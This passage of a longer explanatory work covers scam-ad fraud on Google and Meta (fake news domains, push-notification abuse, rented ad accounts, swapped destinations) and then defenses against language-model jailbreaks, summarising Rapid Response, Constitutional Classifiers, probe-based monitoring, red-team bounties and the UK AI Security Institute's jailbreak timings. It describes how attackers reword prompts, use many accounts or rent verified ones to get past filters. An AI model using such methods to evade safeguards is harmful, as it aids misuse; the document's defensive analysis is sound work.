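Ad fraud takes money from advertisers, who pay for views or clicks that are fake or obtained by deceit. *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* describes a scheme that combined ad fraud with scams against the public. Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues, who wrote it for HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against ad fraud, named the scheme Pushpaganda. The Hacker News (2026) reported on it in April.

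The operators set up 113 domains and filled them with sensational AI-generated articles and pictures, such as stories about $100 phones with impossibly good cameras or a $1,390 payment from the US tax authority. The articles appeared in Google Discover, the personalized news feed on Android phones and in Chrome. The researchers could not tell whether the operators paid for these placements or manipulated Google's ranking.

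A reader who opened an article saw a request to allow notifications, and many people click "Allow" just to get to the page. The site could then send alerts to the phone. Some alerts imitated a missed call from "Mom", while others announced an arrest warrant or a bank deposit. Tapping one opened another of the 113 domains, which asked for permission to send more notifications. Some pages had buttons that opened a new tab while the old one cycled through the operators' other pages and loaded ads on each. Advertisers paid for these ads as if people had chosen to visit the pages. Some of the ads were themselves scams that used deepfakes of celebrities and doctors.

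At the scheme's peak, HUMAN counted about 240 million bid requests in seven days. A bid request is a message that offers an ad space to advertisers, and only some lead to a paid ad. If one in five did, and advertisers paid $1 per thousand ads shown, the operators would have earned $48,000 that week. Replacing all 113 domains at $10 each would have cost $1,130, about four hours' earnings. With AI-written articles to fill the new sites, a blocklist would have had to add the new domains within hours to make the scheme unprofitable.

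HUMAN used such a list anyway, marking ad requests and clicks from the known domains as invalid for its customers, and it watches for new ones. It also gave all 113 domains to Google, which then changed Discover to keep out low-quality, manipulative content. This change should do more than the list because it cuts off the operators' new readers whichever domain they use next, but neither company has published figures on how well it worked. It also doesn't help people who had already allowed the notifications, who have to turn them off separately for each domain.

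## Repeat advertisers on Meta and identity checks

Outsiders can only guess why 41 TamperedChef ads kept running after Google removed the one that researchers had reported. There is more evidence about Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November and December 2025, Reuters published articles about internal Meta documents by Jeff Horwitz, one of them co-written with Engen Tham. The articles, which the Pulitzer Prizes website reproduces among the year's winning work, describe how sure Meta had to be before it banned an advertiser and why it resisted checking who its advertisers were.

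### Bans, penalty prices and strikes

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. If the estimate was lower but still pointed to fraud, Meta let the advertiser keep advertising at a higher price.

If the estimates are accurate, 95 of every 100 advertisers rated at 95% are scammers and five are honest, so a 95% threshold for bans implies that one wrongful ban is about as bad as leaving 19 scammers active. Graham, by comparison, considered a lost legitimate email about ten times worse than a missed spam, and a scam ad can cost its victim far more than a spam message does. Meta also had options besides banning, such as asking suspicious advertisers for identification.

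Meta imposes the higher price through its auction for ad space. In a hypothetical auction, an honest company bids $8 per thousand views and Meta counts only half of a suspected scammer's bid, so the scammer has to bid more than $16 to win. A scammer who earns $12 per thousand views drops out, but one who earns $30 stays and pays Meta about twice as much as before. The penalty therefore drives out the least profitable scams and leaves the most profitable ones running. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly.

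Scam ads were cheap enough that many scammers could probably absorb a penalty. According to the documents, Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or about $1.28 per thousand views. At that price, $100 from one victim pays for 78,000 views. If Meta doubled the price, the scammer would need one such victim in every 39,000 views to cover the cost of the ads.

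A 2024 document says that Meta had to catch a small advertiser promoting financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it. Some of the biggest spenders, known as High Value Accounts, could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. If a new account costs a scammer $30, it adds $3.75 to the cost of each ad if it lasts for eight flagged ads, and six cents if it lasts for 500.

Closing large accounts costs Meta money. Four fraudulent campaigns it removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month. In the first half of that year, according to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Lost revenue from the four campaigns alone would have reached that limit in about two months. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

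When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% violated the company's policies. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets. Better detection alone would not have removed these ads, because Meta's rules allowed them.

### Meta's own figures

Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. One of them projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. He called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025 and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed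 over 159 million scam ads in the full year.

The number of removed ads can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, because that figure counts an ad each time somebody sees it. The number of removals also rises when scammers submit more variants, as Google's totals do. User reports are closer to a measure of harm, but they depend on people reporting what they see. A 2023 document estimates that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Some users may have stopped reporting, but the published documents don't show that this caused the fall in reports about ads.

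Outsiders can search Meta's public Ad Library, but Meta has influenced what they find there. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using the library to look for scams. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. Reuters reported that the staff wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. The deletions did remove those ads from the platforms, but a regulator who repeated the same searches would have overestimated the overall improvement.

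### Ads from domains that Meta already knew

Ads for apps that make fake nude images of real people provide better evidence about repeat advertisers. Meta bans these ads, and several groups have counted them over time.

In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind one such app, CrushAI, and announced new technology to detect the ads. According to The Next Web's *Facebook and Instagram ran nudify-app ads from a single Chinese firm* (2026), the company had run more than 87,000 ads from at least 135 Facebook pages, or about 640 per page. Meta had been taking action against it since 2023. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, later found 4,215 ads that had run for 15 similar services since the announcement.

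In a larger count in 2026, Indicator found at least 11,336 of these ads since February. It reported that Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of them, but 5,909 of the 11,336 (52%) promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found a similar pattern in ads for currency trading and complex financial products. In one week of November 2025, advertisers without the required authorization posted 1,052 of these ads on Meta's platforms. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) reported that 56% came from advertisers the FCA had already flagged to the company.

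These figures show two different failures. A blocklist misses an operator who moves to a new domain and account, so the defender has to match something else, such as payment details. When the domain is already known, the defender only has to check its existing list. Meta told Indicator that criminals were changing their tactics to get around moderation. New wording or images could explain why a classifier missed ads, but a check against the reported domains and publishers should have caught the 5,909.

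A blocklist would probably have stopped fewer than 5,909 ads, since some operators would have bought new domains once Meta blocked the old ones. Investigators are also more likely to find ads from operators they already follow, which may inflate the share of known domains. Still, a blocklist would at least have made operators pay for new domains instead of reusing the old ones for free.

One explanation comes from *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), which draws on interviews with people who have fought ad fraud inside platforms. One interviewee said that platforms generally don't connect an advertising account with things outside the platform, such as a domain. However, Meta did have lists of web addresses, and in early 2025 it shared more than 3,800 belonging to nude-image apps with other technology companies.

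### Throwaway pages and swapped ads

Facebook ads appear under the name of a page, which can be separate from the account that pays for the ads, so an advertiser can run the same campaign from many pages. If Meta removes one page, the campaign continues on the others. If it removes only the ads, the page can post new ones. In 2025 Indicator found that one operator had run 330 more ads through other pages and accounts even though Meta had blocked ads for one of the operator's websites.

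The pages may share an advertising agency that is harder to replace than the pages themselves. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, traced 210 Facebook pages to GatherOne, a Chinese advertising agency. The pages had carried about 30,800 ads for AI and face-swap tools, and just 43 pages ran more than 7,600 ads for nude-image apps. Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages, so it had a reason to check who was behind them. After the report, GatherOne said it would suspend new applications to advertise such services.

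An agency is harder to replace than a page, but blocking it also affects its honest clients. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said a platform often can't stop a fraudulent client of a large reseller without blocking the whole reseller. Platforms differ in how much fraud they tolerate before blocking one. In 2014 the ad exchange AppNexus dropped a third of its customers over suspected fraud.

Scammers can also get around review by changing the ad or its destination after approval. A scammer can submit an ad for phone cases that links to a real shop, wait for Meta to approve it, and then replace the shop with a fake investment site at the same address. The ad and the link haven't changed, so a review done only at submission misses the switch. Or the scammer can run harmless ads for a few weeks to give the account a good record, then start running scam ads.

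A platform can catch the first trick by opening the page again. If it checked every 12 hours, a page that changed at a random time would stay up for six hours on average before the next visit. The scammer could still use cloaking to show the platform's crawler the old shop.

The second trick leaves traces in the account. The *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, proposes that platforms repeat their checks when something relevant about an account changes. Its examples include an account that starts advertising financial services, changes its name, becomes active after a long break, or suddenly promotes a much better-known brand. The last two could also mean that somebody has stolen the account.

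### What an identity check requires

For most ads, Meta asked only for a user account, which anyone could open with a name, a date of birth, and an email address or phone number. A banned advertiser could open another account. Universal advertiser verification would require every advertiser to pass an identity check before running its first ad. Google began introducing this in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta has required an identity document and a confirmed US address for political ads in the United States since 2018.

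An identity document shows who a person is, but not whether that person works for the company in the ad. Ofcom's draft therefore asks platforms to check that connection. An advertiser could:

- enter a code sent to an email address at the company's own domain;
- add a code to the domain's DNS records, where companies also publish their SPF and DKIM settings;
- pay with a corporate card in the company's name.

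The platform could ask one of an agency's clients to vouch for the agency. A scammer imitating a bank would then have to control something that belongs to the bank, which a generative model can't supply.

### What the checks would cost

In the documents Reuters described on December 31, 2025, Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion. Staff thought the company could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. A supplier that works with Google had quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Stone said Meta turned the supplier down because its process took too long, regardless of price.

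Other estimates are much lower. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees put an identity check at about a dollar. Ofcom found prices of about 4 pence to confirm an email address and 5 pence for a phone number. The email and phone checks show only that someone controls the address or phone, so they can't replace the check Meta was pricing.

Losing advertisers could cost Meta more than running the checks. Its staff estimated that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. Some of that loss would come from honest businesses that gave up on the process, but much of it would probably come from advertisers Meta should not have wanted. An internal analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or "low quality" products. Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day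 they open.

Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but canceled the announcement. The documents describe its policy as "reactive only", meaning it would verify everyone only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said verification was only one of several useful measures.

Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and 70% by the end of 2025, by Meta's own definition of verified. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* (2026) reports that Meta aims to reach 90% by the end of 2026, with the rest coming from businesses it considers low-risk. At 2024 revenue, the remaining 10% would be about $16 billion a year.

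### Taiwan's rules

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's response and extended the requirement to all advertisers the following year. Meta's staff understood that the company would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

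The evidence on how well verification works varies widely:

| Where | What changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and Singapore | all advertisers verified | scam ads fell by up to 29% in Meta's own tests |
| Taiwan | verification, fines, government scanning of ads and a reporting portal | investment scam ads fell by 96%, impersonation ads by 94%, according to the government |
| UK, Google only | financial advertisers need FCA authorization or approval | financial scam ads initially fell by almost 100% in 2021, according to the FCA |

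Meta's 29% figure measures the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general, while Taiwan's figures cover two types of scam and include the effects of several other measures. Ofcom also warns that the Taiwanese government did not specify its definitions or its baseline for the 96% drop, so part of it may reflect changes in detection or reporting.

The British result involved a stricter check, in which an advertiser had to show authorization from the financial regulator or approval from an authorized firm. Either is much harder to get than an identity document. The platform still has to recognize which ads are financial. In a test that Ofcom cites, a Reuters reporter submitted an investment ad without declaring it as financial. Meta ran the ad in Britain but stopped it in Australia and asked for proof of a license.

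Some of the ads that Taiwan blocked moved elsewhere. Many scammers target several countries at once, and Meta's system decides where to show their ads. If an advertiser spends $1,000 a day, split equally among five countries, and one of them begins to require verification, the system can spend the same $1,000 in the other four, at $250 each instead of $200. Scams in the first country then fall to zero while the total stays the same. Meta found this kind of shift in its experiments, and according to a March 2025 document, the harm moved along with the revenue. Staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless Meta enforced it worldwide.

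### Rented accounts and false names

A scammer who can't pass a check can rent an account from somebody who has. Horwitz tried this in November 2025 with ads that offered a 10% weekly return, more than 14,000% a year. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, which pass accounts on to smaller resellers. Horwitz told three resellers, based in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia, that he wanted to break Meta's rules, and none refused. Each charged $30 or less to set up an account, plus a slightly higher commission than usual, and had it ready within hours of him paying in cryptocurrency. One of the accounts came from GatherOne.

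Meta approved the ads, which reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. Meta's AI tool also offered ten variants with new pictures and text, including one that promised "a steady weekly income". Horwitz could not choose Taiwan or Singapore because Meta required verification there.

A rented account defeats an identity check because the check applies to the agency, while an unknown client chooses the ads. Meta's systems often took down flagged ads from ordinary accounts immediately, but left those from the large agencies running until a person reviewed them. According to one document, that gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. In one month of 2025, 800 accounts ran $28 million of banned ads, and more than three quarters of that spending came from accounts with this protection. Staff decided against punishing the agencies because Meta would lose too much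 revenue.

Other advertisers use false names. EU law requires platforms to show who paid for an ad, but Indicator found ads for nude-image apps that listed the payer as "ddd" or "111". Disclosures in Taiwan and Singapore were more accurate, probably because Meta checked advertisers' identities there. Where Meta asks for documents, scammers can use AI to forge them, according to Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business.

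Company registration doesn't prove that an advertiser is honest either. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers, broke its rules on deception. Meta responded by charging the company more for ads and only later cut ties. When Reuters went to find the company's listed headquarters, the address did not exist.

Meta had shown that it could reduce these ads without verifying everyone. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of its Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. According to the documents, Meta then disbanded the team after input from Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to increase their efforts worldwide.

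### Ofcom's draft code

In July 2026 Ofcom proposed that large platforms ban an advertiser after one confirmed fraudulent ad instead of counting strikes. Under that rule, the $30 account in the earlier example would add $30 to the cost of each detected scam ad, up from $3.75. Advertisers could appeal if the ad was not fraudulent, the platform had banned the wrong person, or someone had hijacked the account.

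A ban works only if the advertiser can't return easily, which is the problem of cheap pseudonyms again. Ofcom describes advertisers who open new accounts after a ban (phoenixing) and others who switch to accounts they already have (lifeboating). Platforms would have to compare the details of every new account, such as phone numbers and payment cards, with those of banned advertisers. Many platforms accept prepaid cards and other disposable payment methods, which Gurley and Allen's interviewees recommend refusing.

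If a platform suspects an advertiser of fraud but can't confirm it, the draft would also require the platform to restrict the account, for example by capping its spending, limiting its audience or reviewing each ad before it runs. Unlike Meta's penalty prices, a spending cap limits even the most profitable scams and reduces the platform's revenue from suspects instead of increasing it.

Ofcom says no major platform has all the proposed measures in place, and its research found that some check an account only after its ads are running. It expects to publish its final decision by mid-2027. The bans would cover only ads that people in the UK can see, so scammers could move their spending abroad, as they did from Taiwan. Checks in more countries would leave them fewer places to go. In June 2026 Google extended its verification of financial advertisers to 24 more European countries, for a total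 of 42, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code*.

Platforms have less to lose from fraud than the banks behind the online pharmacies, which risked refund claims and fines. A platform that shows a scam ad keeps its fee, because only the advertiser can dispute that payment. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, according to one document. Another document put its revenue from only the scam ads with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Taiwan's fines changed Meta's incentives there. Meta estimated that liability for its users' scam losses in Britain and the EU could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

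## Patching jailbreaks in language models

Someone who jailbreaks a language model wants something from the model itself, such as help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into a company's network, whereas a scammer has to get a message, page or ad in front of a victim. The jailbreaker rewords the request until the model complies. The developer can respond with a patch, a change to the model or its filters that should stop a known jailbreak.

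### Refusal training and classifiers

Developers first train the model to refuse, using examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it tends to respond as the examples do. In a variation that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the model also learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A trained model refuses many harmful requests that weren't in its training examples, which a blocklist can't do. But training produces no list that developers could check for gaps, so they usually find gaps only when somebody tests or attacks the model.

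Some developers add an input classifier that checks the user's request and an output classifier that checks the model's answer. An attacker can word a request in countless ways, but every successful jailbreak must end with the model giving the forbidden help. The answer is therefore closer to a fixed element, like the protocol keywords that a worm has to contain.

A separate classifier is also easier to patch than the model, because retraining the classifier changes only what gets blocked. Retraining the model can change how it answers unrelated questions, so the developer has to test it again.

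### What a patch blocks

When a developer learns of a prompt that gets past its model's refusals, the simplest patch is to store the prompt's hash and refuse any request that matches it. This fails after any small edit, just as it does when the stored hash is of a spam message. An attacker can also get a hundred rewordings from another language model for a few cents.

| Patch | What it stops | What the attacker needs next |
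|---|---|---|
| Hash of the prompt | exact copies | any small edit |
| Text pattern | prompts that contain the chosen phrases | a rewrite without those phrases |
| Classifier trained on the one prompt | prompts that closely resemble it | a looser imitation |
| Classifier trained on many variants | most prompts of that type | an unusual variant or a new type |
| More refusal training | requests that the model learns to recognize | a request unlike those in the training |

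### Rapid Response

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken many new jailbreak defenses within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposes that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly patch their models against each whole type, rather than expect any fixed defense to last.

Their method starts with one successful prompt of a known type. A language model summarizes how it works, then writes new prompts in the same style for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each type. The researchers used these variants and harmless requests to build five defenses. Judo, the spam system, needed many messages to work out one template, whereas this method needs one prompt and generates the rest.

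The team tested the defenses on six types of jailbreak against three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. Some test prompts used the same jailbreaks as the observed examples but asked for different harmful things. Others used altered versions of each type that were absent from the observed examples.

The best defense was an input classifier retrained on the variants. After one observed example of each type, it cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Text patterns written by a language model cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions.

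After the classifier was retrained on the single observed prompt, repeated many times, about 12% of jailbreaks still succeeded across both kinds of test. Retraining it on 1,000 generated variants per type reduced that to about 1.3%. The extra examples helped text patterns much less, only about halving the jailbreak success rate.

Retraining barely increased the classifier's refusals of harmless requests. However, the researchers drew the harmless training examples and test requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which they acknowledge probably helped.

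Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, for example through human review, but they did not measure how long that takes. The exposure window, which the experiment leaves out, would include this delay and the time needed to generate variants, retrain the classifier and check it. The altered versions were also modifications of known types, so the results don't show how the classifier would do against an entirely new type.

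### Training classifiers from written rules

A developer can also start from a description of what to block, without waiting for an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons permit content on high-school chemistry but forbid content on purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers would refuse far more harmless questions.

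A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for the categories. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another program generated new attacks. The team trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results and on harmless material from contractors. The developer can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

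After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic tested an early version through red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. It invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all the harmful requests in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by a cautious estimate. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unprotected model.

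One report at first looked like a successful jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answer and the system had kept sending up to 128 tokens afterward. The fix was to change the surrounding software.

The early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a second one. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, a model protected by the second version refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusal training alone did little against prompts designed to defeat it. The second version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more in every thousand requests, and the model took 23.7% more compute to run. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the early version, which was much stricter.

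### A cheaper system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) got past Anthropic's older design, partly because its output classifier judged answers without the requests that led to them. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the whole conversation. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

To save compute, the defense runs a lightweight check first and sends only suspicious conversations to a check that needs more compute, as AdLens did for ads. The first check can raise many false alarms without bothering users because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

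In the final system, the lightweight check is a linear probe. While the model writes an answer, it computes large sets of internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as the simple classifier in the parcel example added up word weights. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

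The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a second classifier. For these conversations, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks everything with a combined score above 0. A chemistry student's question that scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the classifier gets a combined score of 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25 and passes. Combining the scores works better than using either one alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

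The table compares the four versions. A serious hole is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to older design | Serious holes found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
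| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the final system saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it improves security. If it had been as vulnerable as the older design, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement in refusal rate is also easy to overstate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but the older design's refusal rate was already only 0.073% after they adjusted it.

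At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a developer handling ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Even if 100 of those came from real attackers, the other 4,900 would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic can keep the rate this low partly because the rules cover a narrow subject that few people ask about in detail.

### How long an expert needs

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts working outside Anthropic's bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

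The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides an outside measurement. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined. The time this took varied enormously:

| Tester | What the testers attacked | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes |
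| UK AI Security Institute | the same kind of safeguards in another company's or later system, released six months afterward | over 7 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, 2026 | 6 hours |
| Anthropic's bounty participants | the older classifier design | 27 hours on average, four found |
| Anthropic's bounty participants | one classifier for the whole conversation | 100 hours, one found |
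| Anthropic's bounty participants | the final system with the probe | none found in 1,736 hours |

Anthropic's figures can't be compared directly with the institute's. The bounty participants estimated how long they took to find their jailbreaks, and their skills varied more than those of a specialist team. The institute also looked for answers almost as accurate as an unprotected model's, while Anthropic counted answers with half the detail.

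The testers got the 10-minute result with a vulnerability that was already public, so patching it would have forced them to look for another. For the later system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

Safeguards also vary by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some companies apply their strongest filters only to a few dangerous subjects. A developer's effort on safeguards appears to matter more than the model's capability. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

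The tests of GPT-5.5 show how hard it can be to confirm that a patch works. According to The Decoder, the institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how effective the final version was.

FAR.AI, a research organization, has measured the cost of a jailbreak in dollars, a measure similar to the replacement cost in earlier sections. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions, which sought reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Withstanding one set of tests does not make a model unbreakable, but the gap shows that some developers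 had not adopted defenses that others already used. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of measures that other developers already use.

### Bans, identity checks and limits on attempts

An attacker can reword a prompt with almost no effort, but a new account takes some time or money. A developer can therefore make jailbreaking slower or more expensive by acting against the accounts that send jailbreaks.

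In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organizations, and that a small number of the attacks had succeeded. The company banned the accounts as it identified them, over about ten days. Bans are slower than filters, but they can be based on everything an account has done. Two hundred requests for network code aimed at one company look suspicious together, even though each may look innocent on its own.

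Limits on repeated attempts slow the search for a jailbreak. Anthropic's testers sent about 114 attempts an hour to the final system and took 30 hours to find the one serious hole, or about 3,400 attempts at that pace. Suppose the classifier blocks half of all attempts, and the developer suspends an account for the rest of the day after ten blocks. An attacker with one account could then make about 20 attempts a day, and the same search would take 171 days.

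An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in less than two days, so the limit achieves little if accounts are free. At $30 each, the price Horwitz paid to rent his advertising accounts, 100 accounts would cost $3,000. Bounty programs presumably don't ban their participants, so the hours in the table don't include the cost of accounts.

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a government ID check for organizations that want to use some of its most advanced models through its API. One ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, a limit that resembles Friedman and Resnick's proposal to allow each person one pseudonym per community. As in advertising, an attacker can get around the check by renting or stealing a verified account.

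Identity checks can also reduce wrongful refusals. Most people will never trigger a filter for chemical weapons, but a toxicologist may trigger it every week and could lose their account under a strict rule on blocked requests. A developer that knows where the toxicologist works can allow more. Identity checks are especially useful in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The UK AI Security Institute notes that safeguards are easier to build for subjects with few legitimate uses.

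### Delaying a release

A developer can also keep a model away from most attackers by releasing it to only a few customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos because the model can carry out cyberattacks. The company knows who these customers are, so an attacker would first have to get into one of their accounts.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training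 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The pause shows that Anthropic did not consider its filters good enough for its next models, despite the January test results. Filters have to meet a higher standard as models become more capable, because one failure in 198,000 attempts may be acceptable for a model that gives an attacker modest help but too many for one that could do most of the attacker's work.

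A delay by one company protects the public only as long as nobody else offers an equally capable model. The UK institute found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos in its cyber tests, and GPT-5.5 was already available to everyone in ChatGPT. Attackers who could not access Mythos could try to jailbreak GPT-5.5 instead. Amodei also wants legislation covering every frontier developer, which would partly solve this problem. His proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

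### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

Variants that are easy to generate help defenders as well as spammers and jailbreakers. A model developer can generate a thousand versions of a jailbreak as easily as an attacker can, and train a classifier on all of them before the attacker tries the second. Email providers can do the same with spam, but they can't check what a scammer will do with a reply. A developer controls the model that produces the harmful answer, so it can check the answer too.

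A spammer needs many messages to get through, while someone jailbreaking a model may need only one success. Suppose a filter lets through 1.3% of attempts, the rate that remained in the *Rapid Response* experiment. A spammer who sends a million messages gets 13,000 delivered, which at Graham's 15 replies per million produces about 0.2 replies, too few to sustain the business. If somebody who wants one harmful answer makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.987^100, or 73%. Real attempts, like variants of a scam ad, are not independent, but a determined attacker can keep trying.

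Patching a jailbreak also doesn't take back the information someone has already obtained with it, whereas blocking a phishing page protects everyone who would have visited later. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid patching may be inadequate on its own when a single harmful answer can directly cause great damage.

But many dangerous projects need far more than one answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need detailed and correct help with nearly every step of making a weapon, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten leaves such a person stuck, and a long series of requests gives the developer time to notice and close the account. But an expert missing a single step may need only one answer.

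Payment blocking hurt the online pharmacies but is of little use against jailbreaks. A person who wants to cause harm may not be trying to earn anything, so there is no income for a bank to cut off and no break-even point at which the attack stops being worthwhile. They may also be willing to spend much more than the $300 it took to break two of the models in FAR.AI's test. Banks can still act against criminals who jailbreak a model to write phishing pages, because those criminals have to collect money, but this doesn't prevent the jailbreak.

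Most of these defenses disappear with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users run the model on their own computers, so no operator can close accounts, limit attempts or check requests. Users can also switch off any separate classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The institute has seen early evidence that this works, but it isn't yet clear how well developers can do it without also losing useful knowledge.

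Safeguards on closed models can still give defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute calls the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its wide availability to attackers an adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders can, for example, fix the software flaws that a new model can find. In cybersecurity the buffer is getting shorter. According to the institute, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.
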